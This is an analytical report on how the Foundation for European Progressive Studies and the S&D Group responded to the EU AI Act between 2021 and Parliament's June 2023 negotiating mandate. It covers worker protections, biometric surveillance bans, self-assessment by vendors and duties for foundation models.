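# The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) on the EU AI Act

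## FEPS, the S&D Group and the law proposed in 2021

The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) is a Brussels think tank that works for Europe's socialist and social democratic parties. From 2021 it published on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In the same years the Socialists and Democrats (the S&D Group), the social democratic members of the European Parliament, were negotiating the law. The member who led the group's work on it also wrote in FEPS's magazine, so the group's positions are easy to mistake for the think tank's.

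### The foundation and the parliamentary group

FEPS began in 2008 as a European political foundation, a type of body that EU law provides for alongside the European parties. It is affiliated with the Party of European Socialists (PES), the federation of Europe's social democratic parties. Such foundations are meant to bring national foundations and academics together at European level. FEPS has 76 member organisations (39 full members, 32 observers and 5 ex officio members), including the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung in Germany and the Fondation Jean-Jaurès in France.

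FEPS describes itself as "associated with – but independent from" the PES and the S&D Group. *Foundation for European Progressive Studies*, its entry in the register kept by the EU's authority for European parties and foundations (APPF), lists the PES as the affiliated party and September 2017 as the date of registration. Independence is harder to check from outside. Most of FEPS's money comes from the European Parliament, which also funds the foundations of rival party families, so FEPS does not rely on the S&D Group for most of its funding. The two are linked more through people than through money. Maria João Rodrigues, FEPS's president while the law was being made, was a former vice-president of the S&D Group, and its secretary general, László Andor, was a former EU commissioner for employment. The S&D Group's website calls FEPS "the think tank of the progressive political family at EU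 level", a phrase FEPS also uses for itself.

Members of the S&D Group sit in Parliament, where they table amendments, bargain with other groups and vote on legislation. FEPS has no vote and needs no majority, so it can recommend measures the S&D Group could never get through Parliament. If a FEPS study goes further than a text the S&D Group voted for, that may mean the two disagreed, or only that the politicians had to compromise.

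### Whose view a text gives

FEPS's policy studies are the best evidence of its own position. The main one from the AI Act's first year is *No digitalisation without representation*, on workers' power in the digital workplace. FEPS and four national foundations published it under their own names on 24 November 2021. The study makes recommendations to the EU institutions, the member states, data protection authorities and trade unions.

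Articles in The Progressive Post, FEPS's political magazine, are weaker evidence of FEPS's own position. FEPS launched the magazine on 25 May 2016 as a quarterly in English, French and German (FEPS, 2016). Andor is its publishing director and chairs the editorial board, so FEPS chooses what goes in, but the contributors are politicians, academics and activists who sign their own pieces. The magazine can state its own position in an editorial. In the editorial of *European Social Democracy at Historical Crossroads* (The Progressive Post, 2025), editor-in-chief Hedwig Giusto wrote of "our position" on LGBTIQ+ rights, and offered the issue as a whole as "food for thought" for progressive parties. Without such an editorial, a signed article shows that FEPS thought its author's argument worth printing, but not that FEPS agrees with it.

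The S&D Group's public statements and votes are both evidence of its position, but the votes are better evidence. Statements made after a vote tend to present a compromise as a victory, so they are a fair guide to what the group wanted credit for but a weaker guide to what it originally wanted.

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D Group, was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI Act, the members who draft Parliament's version of a law and defend it in negotiations. The European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) names the other as Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Benifei also assessed the proposal in an article for The Progressive Post, which appeared on the website of FEPS (2021) just over two weeks after the Commission presented the proposal. The byline gives his S&D post and his role as co-rapporteur, but no post at FEPS. The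 article is evidence of the S&D Group's position and not independent evidence of FEPS's, even though FEPS published it and, according to FEPS's *Brando Benifei* page, he appeared at several of its events.

FEPS probably added "co-rapporteur" to Benifei's byline some time after the article appeared. An early briefing, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, lists him as the only rapporteur, with a single committee provisionally in charge. The timing matters a little because a rapporteur speaks for Parliament as well as for a party, and Benifei may have written some of the article in his role as rapporteur.

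### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defined AI very broadly, as software that uses any technique on an annexed list to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Later that year, the Oxford researcher Aislinn Kelly-Lyth noted in *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management* that even a program that uses statistics to generate recommendations would count. But most such programs would have faced no new duties, because the duties depended on a system's purpose.

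The Commission sorted uses into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** uses that the proposal banned as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights.
- **High:** uses that stayed legal if the system met set requirements.
- **Limited:** uses that mainly called for openness, so that people would know they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at an image that software had made or altered.
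- **Minimal:** everything else, with voluntary codes of conduct at most. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, gives video games and spam filters as examples and puts the vast majority of AI systems here.

Article 5 contained four bans. Two covered manipulation, one through subliminal techniques and the other through exploiting a group's vulnerability due to age or disability. Both applied only where the system distorted people's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A third stopped public authorities, but not private companies, from scoring people's trustworthiness on their social behaviour or personality, if the score led to unfavourable treatment that was disproportionate or unrelated to the context in which the data was collected.

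The remaining ban, the most complicated, covered real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, as it happens, by their face or another bodily trait. The proposal barred its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, except to find victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to trace suspects of certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to authorise each use beforehand, although in an emergency the police could request authorisation after they had started. A member state also had to pass a national law before its police could use the exceptions. The ban did not cover identification from recordings.

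None of this would have changed much at work. Kelly-Lyth thought only the ban on subliminal techniques was potentially relevant there, and it would have covered few workplace tools, partly because the manipulation had to be intentional. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabs that pushes them to drive longer than is safe. Existing EU law would probably forbid that already.

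Any new protection for workers therefore had to come from the high-risk rules. An AI system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already required an outside body to check, as with some medical devices. It was also high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure.

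One of the eight areas was "employment, workers management and access to self-employment", which had two entries. The first covered recruitment. The second covered promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks, and the monitoring and evaluation of people at work. These make up most of what specialists call algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. The Commission could later add uses within the eight areas but could not add an area. Before adding a use, it had to consider, among other things, how far people depended on the system's output and whether an imbalance of power left them vulnerable to whoever was using it, both of which often apply to employees.

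Article 10 required the data sets used for a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and suited to the people and setting for which the provider intended the system. Developers had to check the data for gaps and possible biases. They could process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, under safeguards where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A vendor would have had trouble defending a hiring tool meant for all of Europe but trained only on job applications from one country.

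Article 14 required the system to be designed so that people could oversee it while it was running. The provider could build the oversight into the system or specify measures for the customer to take. The person overseeing it had to be able to understand its limits, resist the habit of trusting its output too readily ("automation bias"), overrule it and stop it. For example, a manager shown an employee's productivity score had to be free to ignore it. The article gave the employee no part in the oversight.

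Other articles required risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Nearly all of these duties fell on the provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The 2021 text called the body using the system the "user", which the final law changed to "deployer". In early documents about AI at work, "user" therefore means the employer, not the worker. An employer had to follow the instructions, monitor how the system ran, give it relevant data and keep its logs. Kelly-Lyth compared this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which the employer usually carries most of the burden, rather than the vendor. The GDPR also gives rights to the people whose data a firm processes, but the proposal had no equivalent category for the people on whom an AI system is used, or for their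 representatives.

The proposal required providers to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a procedure from product safety law that ends with the CE mark found on toys and travel adaptors. Article 43 set out who would carry out the assessment, and for most systems the provider had no choice. Products that already needed an outside assessor still needed one. Biometric systems also needed one, unless the provider had applied harmonised European standards, which did not yet exist. For the employment uses in Annex III, the provider did the assessment itself.

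Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and Kelly-Lyth accepted that it can work where the requirements are clear. But "representative" is a much vaguer standard for a data set than not overheating is for a plug, and the worry was that vendors would approve their own products without proper scrutiny. A recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, implied that outside checks might extend to more systems after the first years, but it set no date. Until then, the safeguards were national market surveillance authorities, which could intervene once a system was on sale, and a public database of high-risk systems. The database would include each tool's instructions for use, which Kelly-Lyth thought trade unions might learn from.

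### How the proposal became law

The Commission drafts an EU regulation, and Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, must then agree on it as equals. In Parliament, the rapporteurs prepare a text with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. On the AI Act, the shadow rapporteurs came from the conservatives, liberals, Greens and the Left, among others, so Benifei could not base the text only on what the S&D Group wanted. The full Parliament then votes on a negotiating mandate, while the Council settles its own position. Negotiators from both institutions meet in a trilogue, closed talks in which the Commission also takes part, and whatever they agree goes back to Parliament and the Council for approval. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without having to be written into national law.

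The main dates for the AI Act were these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission presents its proposal.
- 29 November 2021: the presidency of the Council of the EU circulates a first, partial compromise text.
- 6 December 2022: the Council agrees its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its negotiating mandate, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), and sends the file to trilogue.
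- 9 December 2023: the negotiators reach a deal.
- 13 March and 21 May 2024: Parliament and then the Council approve the final text.
- 13 June 2024: the official date of Regulation 2024/1689, as in EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206 EU* (2021).
- 1 August 2024: the regulation enters into force.

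## 2021: first responses to the Commission's proposal

In the article that FEPS published on 7 May 2021, Benifei called the proposal "an excellent base" and welcomed its four levels of risk. The Commission had said for months that it would regulate only high-risk uses, and Benifei read the four levels as a response to members of Parliament and campaigners who wanted finer distinctions. In March, 116 members from across the political groups, including Benifei, had written to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asking that fundamental rights come first. She agreed on the need to "go further" than strict obligations where a use was clearly incompatible with those rights. Benifei took the bans in Article 5 as confirmation of that position.

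Benifei counted "mass surveillance" among the banned uses, which was an overstatement, since the proposal restricted only live identification by the police, with several exceptions. Later in the article he was more cautious. He thought the proposal was a substantial improvement on a draft leaked a week earlier, because it narrowed the exceptions and required a judge's authorisation, but he still feared that some member states would interpret the exceptions widely. His fear was reasonable because the exceptions depended on national laws.

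Benifei's other main criticism was about the monitoring of workers. Annex III covered software that measures how long a teleworker sits at the computer or estimates an employee's mood from a phone call, but Article 43 let the vendor assess such software itself. He thought it could be "very dangerous" to regulate such an invasive practice so loosely, especially as the vendor might be based outside the EU. The vendor would attach the CE mark and start selling, and overburdened market surveillance authorities would discover any violation only after the damage was done, for example after an employee had lost a job over a faulty productivity score. Benifei had the same worry about tools for allocating social benefits, controlling migration and preventing crime, which were also listed in Annex III.

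### The October resolution on police use of AI

In October 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Petar Vitanov of the S&D Group was the rapporteur. The resolution called on the Commission to ban any processing of biometric data by law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. Opponents tried to delete that request but lost by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to figures from Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member, in Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. The resolution was not binding and did not change the AI Act proposal.

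The S&D Group's press statement, *S&Ds on artificial intelligence*, credited an "S&D-led progressive majority" with calling for a ban on facial recognition by police and judicial authorities. Vitanov, quoted in the statement, spoke more narrowly of a moratorium on facial recognition for law enforcement, for as long as the technology proved ineffective or led to discriminatory results. He also opposed predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance. A moratorium on those terms could end once the software became accurate enough, but the objection to mass surveillance would remain because it does not depend on accuracy.

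The vote showed that a majority in Parliament was willing to go further than Benifei had asked in May, when he accepted the Commission's framework for live identification but worried about how governments would use it. But the debate was about policing, and the S&D Group's statement on it did not mention the workplace.

### The objections in FEPS's study

FEPS gave its own view of the proposal that November, in Justin Nogarede's *No digitalisation without representation*. The study starts from the claim that employers increasingly exercise power through how they collect data and feed it to algorithms. This could in theory improve the quality of work, but FEPS thought that so far it had mainly expanded surveillance and control of workers. Most of the study is about making better use of the GDPR at work. Nogarede discussed the AI Act in section 8.2, where he accepted that AI systems for managing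 workers belonged in the high-risk category but objected to almost all the consequences of that classification.

Kelly-Lyth's basic complaint was that the proposal addressed developers and employers but gave workers no right to be consulted or to complain. The GDPR lets people take a complaint to a data protection authority and then to court, and lets organisations act on their behalf. Under the AI Act proposal, a warehouse worker who suspected that a scheduling tool discriminated could write to the market surveillance authority, but neither the worker nor their union had a comparable right to a decision. The worker might also learn little about the tool. Kelly-Lyth pointed out that the transparency article was meant to inform users, meaning employers, and suggested giving workers access to the vendor's technical documentation, which would include the system's accuracy for specific groups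 of people. Drivers for Uber and Ola had already used the GDPR in Dutch courts to obtain some information about the algorithms that managed them.

The European Trade Union Confederation had made a similar complaint months earlier in *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence fails to address the workplace dimension*, so FEPS was mostly joining an existing union position.

Nogarede also asked who would decide what the proposal's vaguer words meant. It called for "adequate" oversight and "representative" data but did not say who would judge either. For example, a vendor might train a productivity tool on the records of full-time warehouse staff, and an employer might then use it on a workforce that is half part-time. The vendor might call the data representative of warehouse work, the employer might have no opinion, and the part-timers would probably disagree. In practice,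 the vendor's interpretation would stand unless an authority intervened.

Oversight raised the same difficulty. The leaked draft had said that the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard it without fear of negative consequences, but the Commission removed those words from the official proposal. A team leader could therefore be technically able to overrule the software and still expect trouble from senior management for doing so. The vendor was left to judge whether that was adequate oversight, although it had no say in how the employer treated team leaders.

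Nogarede expected self-assessment under the AI Act to repeat the weaknesses of the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation makes the assessment itself, does not normally have to publish it, and has to ask for the views of the people affected only where "appropriate". The AI Act proposal had the same basic flaw, because it left the assessment to a party with an interest in a favourable result. It was worse in one respect, because a vendor would assess its product before knowing who would buy it, whereas an employer who assesses its own data processing at least knows the workplace.

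The Commission's approach has some merit. It gave vendors a strong reason to be careful, since those whose data broke the rules risked a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover or €30 million, whichever was higher. Outside assessors don't guarantee rigour, since most are private firms that the vendor chooses. Nor had the Commission singled workers out for weak protection, because nearly every use in Annex III was open to self-assessment. But a fine deters only if someone is likely to find the violation, which makes Nogarede's next objection more convincing.

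He argued that the bodies meant to make the system work lacked the expertise to do so. Much of the detail would come from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. A vendor that followed their standards could presume that it complied with the law, so these organisations would in effect help to decide how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool. They had long experience of electrical and mechanical safety but almost none of fundamental rights. The market surveillance authorities were mostly government departments and agencies used to checking products. The Commission estimated that enforcing the whole Act would take between one and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level, while the larger data protection authorities have hundreds of employees and struggle to enforce one law.

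The proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board could not fill the gap either, because it would advise national authorities and had no power to decide. The GDPR's equivalent, the European Data Protection Board, can settle some disputes between national authorities with a binding decision. Under the AI Act proposal, the Commission would make the final decision, and only where countries disagreed over a measure such as taking a system off the market. If authorities in two countries interpreted "representative" differently, the Board could recommend a common interpretation, but neither authority would have to adopt it.

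Nogarede's last objection was to classing automated dismissal as high-risk, which left it legal. He suggested that the EU might ban it instead. Benifei had listed software for ending employment contracts among the high-risk applications without asking whether it should be legal. A ban would have been clearer in principle but hard to draft. The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, with some exceptions, but an employer can often avoid the restriction by having a manager approve the result. Anyone drafting a ban would have had to specify how much thought the manager must give to each dismissal.

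### Could the Act weaken national labour law?

Nogarede's most disputed claim was that the AI Act might leave some workers with less protection than they already had. National courts must set aside national rules that conflict with an EU regulation. The Commission based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can circulate freely. Where the common rules settle a matter completely, member states may not add stricter ones, with narrow exceptions. In the preamble, the Commission wrote that the regulation would prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI unless the regulation explicitly authorised them to.

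Suppose national law gives a works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, a veto over software for monitoring staff. A vendor assesses its monitoring tool, attaches the CE mark and sells it to an employer whose works council then vetoes it. The vendor could argue in court that the EU already sets the requirements for such tools and that the veto is therefore an additional national barrier to a lawful product. A court that agreed would have to disregard the veto. The regulation's broad definition of AI added to the problem, because the regulation could be read as covering the whole field while imposing duties on only a small part of it. Member states might then lose the power to regulate the rest, even though no EU rules would apply to it.

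Nogarede took this argument from Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer. De Stefano (2021), in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, criticised the official proposal, although the post is dated 16 April, five days before the Commission presented that text. He first wrote about the leaked draft, and De Martin (2021), in *The EU draft Regulation on AI*, a message to a mailing list on 16 April, linked to the post under that original title. De Stefano rewrote and retitled the post on the day the official proposal came out, but the blog kept the old date. Nogarede cited the revised version.

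In the revised post, De Stefano noted that several member states ban or severely limit technology for monitoring workers, and that such laws often require employers to involve unions and works councils before using it. He added that Spain had just introduced rules on algorithmic transparency at work. The proposal never mentioned unions or employers' associations. He warned that it might become a "ceiling" for labour protection when it should have been a "floor".

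He developed the point with Antonio Aloisi, another labour lawyer, in Social Europe's *Artificial intelligence and workers' rights* (2021), which appeared two weeks before the FEPS study. They thought a court might find co-determination, the legal right of workers' representatives to take part in a company's decisions, disproportionate compared with the Act's lighter safeguards. There was some precedent in the *Viking* and *Laval* cases of 2007, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated industrial action by trade unions as a restriction on companies' free movement that the unions had to justify.

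The best reply was Article 29(2) of the proposal, which left users' other duties under EU or national law untouched. Kelly-Lyth read it as meaning that employers would stay bound by the existing rules. An employer's duty to obtain a works council's consent looks very much like such a duty. It also governs the employer's use of software rather than its sale, and while the proposal clearly harmonised the sale of AI systems, it was much less clear that it harmonised their use.

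That clause, however, covered only high-risk systems. It might not cover an AI feature in ordinary office software that was sold for another purpose but could track staff. Oddly, national rules on riskier tools would then be better protected than national rules on less risky ones. The Court of Justice has sometimes preserved stricter national rules by reading an EU law narrowly, as it did with tobacco packaging in *Philip Morris*. But the directive's wording in that case limited it to harmonising certain aspects of packaging, and the AI Act proposal had no such wording. Despite her reading of Article 29(2), Kelly-Lyth called the possible deregulatory effect perhaps the most concerning aspect of the Act.

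The Commission had also said that the proposal was without prejudice to the GDPR. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or by collective agreement. De Stefano and Aloisi argued that the AI Act could not override such rules without contradicting the Commission's claim. This is a good argument, but it covers only rules on personal data, and works councils also have a say over matters such as the pace of work and safety. De Stefano and Aloisi therefore wanted an explicit clause protecting present and future labour law, and Kelly-Lyth wanted one modelled on Article 88.

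The danger was real but uncertain, and a few added sentences could remove most of it. Legislators later added a recital, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, under which the law should not affect national labour law. Cristofolini (2024), writing in an Italian labour law journal, described the adopted Act as a minimum framework that leaves room for more favourable rules and collective agreements. Nogarede was writing in 2021, when the text lacked this protection and could still be changed, so Cristofolini's later reading does not show that Nogarede was wrong.

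### What FEPS recommended

Nogarede's recommendations would have involved more people in checking workplace software. He wanted audits of the systems employers use, a stronger role for works councils and unions, and an EU-wide body to certify workplace software.

The certification body was the most direct answer to his criticisms of the AI Act. It would have made the first assessment instead of the vendor, and it could have built up expertise that 27 sets of national authorities were unlikely to acquire separately. It was also the hardest recommendation to carry out, because it would have needed new EU legislation, money and agreement on what the body should test. Even a very good certifier would assess the product before an employer had installed it, and much of the harm such a tool can do depends on the workplace. The same scheduling software can help nurses swap shifts or leave shop staff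 not knowing their hours for the next day.

Audits could catch some of those problems after installation, and a works council could catch others, because its members know how a manager uses a score. But works councils rarely employ data scientists, and many European workers have no works council. The three measures also depended on one another. For example, a union with a right to be consulted but no audit to read would have to rely on the vendor's account of the product.

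Much of the study's advice was about using the GDPR, which was already in force, so some of it could be acted on without waiting for the AI Act.

FEPS and Benifei both thought it wrong to let vendors self-assess the software that monitors and evaluates workers, and both doubted that market surveillance authorities would find violations in time. FEPS went further on collective rights. Nogarede wanted workers' representatives to help decide how employers use such systems, while Benifei wanted better safeguards for workers but gave unions and works councils no role in providing them. His article was a short first reaction, so this omission is weak evidence that he or the S&D Group opposed the idea.

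## 2022 to June 2023: Parliament's negotiating mandate and the debate in FEPS's magazine

Two years after Benifei's first reaction to the proposal, Parliament adopted a negotiating mandate that gave workers' representatives a say when employers introduce AI, though a smaller one than his summary suggests. The mandate also banned live facial recognition in public places and set duties for the developers of the models behind chatbots. The S&D Group took this position into the trilogue.

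### How the ban on live identification won a majority

The civil liberties and internal market committees debated Benifei and Tudorache's draft report on 11 May 2022. Several S&D members said they would table amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. Benifei said he would ask for an impact assessment that took better account of vulnerable people. Members had tabled some 3,000 amendments by the end of June, according to the news agency's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*.

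The S&D Group and the Greens needed more votes for a ban. Tudorache's liberal group, Renew, was the third largest in Parliament. He at first opposed the ban because he saw a legitimate role for facial recognition in policing, but by September he had changed his mind. He told Politico that most of his group now supported a ban because exemptions for the police would be very difficult to control (remarks repeated in Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*). Some governments, however, were pushing for more exemptions, for example to protect critical infrastructure.

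The committees adopted their text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. In a separate vote they rejected an attempt by the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, to allow live identification in some cases. The EPP did get one concession. The committees' text, as described in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, let police search recordings after a serious crime if a court authorised it. The other groups were therefore surprised when the EPP tabled new amendments the week before the plenary vote. These would have restored the Commission's exceptions for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes.

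The plenary debate on 13 June, covered in Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, was heated. Geoffroy Didier of the EPP accused the left and centre of refusing to use AI to protect children and catch criminals. His colleague Jeroen Lenaers argued more moderately that the Commission's exceptions were narrow and balanced. Petar Vitanov, who had steered the October 2021 resolution on police use of AI, replied for the S&D Group that people who wanted to hide from the cameras would find a way and innocent people would "pay the price".

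Parliament rejected the EPP's amendments the next day and adopted the mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, Benifei said afterwards that the attempt to reopen the agreement had "totally failed", but that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the report as a whole. The 499 votes are therefore good evidence of support for the mandate overall, but not for the ban, which was its most disputed part. The trilogue began on the evening of the vote.

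### What the mandate banned

Benifei summarised the mandate issue by issue in *Tightening the guardrails for AI* (2023), which The Progressive Post published the day after the vote. He wrote "as Socialists and Democrats" on facial recognition, so the article gives the S&D Group's view of the result rather than FEPS's.

His account of the main rule is accurate. The amendments the European Parliament adopted deleted every exception for live identification in publicly accessible spaces. They also deleted the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so the ban would have applied to a shopping centre or a football club as well as to the police. For recordings, the mandate allowed identification only with a court's prior authorisation, and only where strictly necessary for a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

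The EPP had a point that Parliament's position would restrict the police. Police looking for a missing child could not have searched recordings unless they could connect the disappearance with a serious crime, and they could not have used the exception for recordings to prevent an attack. The argument for accepting these limits is that a live search for one face has to scan everybody who walks past the camera. Even a rarely used exception for live searches would also have given police a reason to install the equipment in advance.

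Benifei overstated the ban's effect at borders. He wrote that the ban made it impossible to use facial recognition against illegal immigration or to defend national borders, which "clearly fall under 'public places'". But the mandate also added an entry to Annex III, which lists high-risk systems that are allowed under conditions, for systems that border authorities use for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people. The two provisions are consistent if the new entry covers only places closed to the public, or identification that is not live, but then much facial recognition at borders would have remained legal.

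Campaigners also thought the mandate was weak on migration. In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the biometric bans. But they criticised Parliament for not banning AI that helps authorities push migrants back illegally or profile them in a discriminatory way.

Other new bans covered predictive policing, facial recognition databases built by scraping images from the internet, and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity. The ban that mattered most for employees was on software that infers people's emotions at work, in education, in policing and at borders. In 2021 Benifei had complained that vendors could self-assess tools that estimate an employee's mood from a phone call. Parliament now wanted to outlaw these tools, but his article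 did not mention this. In *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, the S&D Group claimed credit for the ban in border management, law enforcement and education but left out the workplace.

### A new test for high-risk systems

The Commission had proposed treating every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Under Parliament's mandate, a listed system was high-risk only if it also posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, harm to the environment counted too. Whether a risk was significant depended on how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm would be, and on whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. Benifei warned that applying the test would be "delicate".

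The vendor would apply it first. If a vendor believed that its scheduling tool posed no significant risk, it would have to send a reasoned notification to the national supervisory authority, which would have three months to object. A vendor that misclassified its tool and started selling it before the three months were up would risk a fine. If the authority did not object, the vendor could sell the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, although the authority could still step in later if the tool proved dangerous.

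There is a reasonable argument for such a filter, because Annex III describes uses in broad terms, and a recruitment tool that only puts CVs into a standard format probably does not need the full set of requirements. But in *MEPs leave workers’ rights loophole in AI Act*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the test a major loophole. It expected vendors to admit that their tools posed some risk to workers, deny that the risk was significant, and look for the most lenient authority.

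The mandate only partly addressed the last of these worries. A vendor selling in several countries would have to notify a new EU AI Office, but a national authority would still do the review. The worry about vendors' own judgement is more serious, given Nogarede's objection that national authorities lacked the expertise and staff to check such tools. Three months is a short time for an understaffed authority to find out how a tool affects people at work. The ETUC was less accurate about the Commission's text. It said the text left manufacturers to rank their own technology, which is closer to what Parliament adopted.

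Parliament also added to the high-risk list AI that influences voters, the systems that recommend content on the largest social media platforms, software that monitors students during exams, and AI that decides eligibility for health and life insurance. The Commission had already listed essential services and migration, which Benifei also presented as extensions, and Parliament added further uses within both areas.

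He did not mention that the entry on employment had become broader in one respect and narrower in another. It now included software that "materially influence[s]" a decision on hiring, promotion or dismissal, which made it harder for an employer to avoid the rules by having a manager sign off the result. But it now covered task allocation only if it was based on a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics. Software that assigned deliveries purely by distance would no longer have been covered, even if it set an exhausting pace.

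### What employers would have to do

Benifei described an obligation on employers "to involve the trade unions in an agreement" before introducing an AI system. The adopted text was weaker, requiring employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" and to inform the employees affected. An employer that consulted properly but failed to get an agreement could still introduce the system.

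The article may be loosely worded. In the S&D Group's statement on the day of the vote, Benifei correctly spoke of "mandatory consultation", but the statement itself used the phrase about "reaching an agreement". Both the statement and the article gave the impression that the duty covered any AI at work, when it covered only high-risk systems. A vendor that persuaded the authority that its monitoring tool posed no significant risk would therefore also have freed its customers from the duty to consult.

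The consultation had to follow Directive 2002/14/EC, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees. That directive lets each country choose whether to cover companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, so many small firms would probably have been exempt. The requirement was still more than Benifei had asked for in 2021, when he gave unions no role, but less than FEPS's study had recommended and less than the co-determination that some national laws already provide.

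The mandate did more to protect those national laws. De Stefano and Nogarede had feared that the Act would become a ceiling for labour protection. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the regulation would not stop member states from keeping or introducing rules "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI, or from allowing more favourable collective agreements. The preamble still barred national restrictions on AI unless the regulation explicitly authorised them, but the new paragraph did so. It also applied to all AI systems that employers use, whereas the clause Kelly-Lyth had relied on covered only high-risk ones.

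The European Parliament adopted a recital stating that the regulation should not affect national labour law, the right to strike or collective bargaining. Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists an almost identically worded amendment under the name of René Repasi, a German S&D member. The amendment is better evidence of the S&D group's influence than the group's press statement because it came before the compromise.

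Employers and other deployers also had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They had to:

- describe what they would use the system for, where and for how long;
- identify who was likely to be affected, including any specific risks to vulnerable groups;
- check that the use complied with fundamental rights law;
- plan how to reduce the harms they had found, and set up oversight and a way to handle complaints.

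A deployer that could not produce a plan to reduce the harms had to inform the authority and not use the system. Benifei argued for the assessment on the grounds that only the end user knows the context and the people on whom it will use a system. Nogarede had made much the same point against assessments by vendors.

The assessment addressed only part of his objection, because employers would be judging their own plans. Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms would have to notify the authority, involve representatives of the people affected "to best extent possible" and give them six weeks to respond. The bodies they could consult included unions. Only public authorities and certain designated companies would have to publish a summary of the results, so a union at an ordinary private firm might be consulted without ever seeing the finished assessment.

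Two other amendments addressed complaints from 2021. One required that people overseeing a high-risk system have the "necessary support and authority" to do the job, although the mandate did not restore the leaked draft's protection against negative consequences for overruling the software. The other let individuals or groups complain to a national supervisory authority about a system that affected them, according to the European Parliament's summary. Kelly-Lyth had criticised the proposal for lacking such a right. Chander and Jakubowska wrote that Parliament refused to extend the right to public-interest organisations.

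The AI Office would support national authorities, coordinate joint investigations and mediate in serious disagreements between them. Unlike the board in the original proposal, it would be independent of the Commission, but it could not issue binding decisions, as the European Data Protection Board can.

### Foundation models

In May 2022 Tudorache assured vendors of general-purpose systems that they would bear no "regulatory burden". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in May 2023 the committees voted for an article imposing duties on the developers of "foundation models". The mandate defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

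Benifei wrote that developers would have to look for foreseeable risks, including risks to people's health, safety and rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and set up controls for them. He was describing only the first duty in the text. Before release, developers would also have to check their data sources for bias, have the model tested with the help of independent experts, limit its energy use, register it in an EU database and write documentation for companies building on it. If the model generated content such as text or images, they would have to disclose that AI had made it, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Open-source models were not exempt.

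The S&D Group said in its statement that it had "successfully pushed" to cover systems like ChatGPT. That may be true, but Tudorache told Parliament that all the political groups agreed on these rules, so supporting them did little to distinguish the S&D Group from the others. Benifei's idea of applying the rules on foundation models and generative AI before the rest of the Act was more distinctive, though he called it a personal opinion.

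### The other two articles in the dossier

A search found no FEPS study from these years on biometric surveillance or general-purpose AI. FEPS was still working on AI in the workplace, and in March 2023 it launched a programme on algorithmic management with Nordic partners. Its magazine covered the mandate more broadly in a dossier of three signed articles, including Benifei's.

The Progressive Post's introduction to the dossier, *Regulating AI*, welcomed the vote as the "first serious attempt to regulate AI globally" and hoped for "tight guardrails". It took no position on the ban, the significant risk test or the duties of employers, so it shows little more than the magazine's general support for the law.

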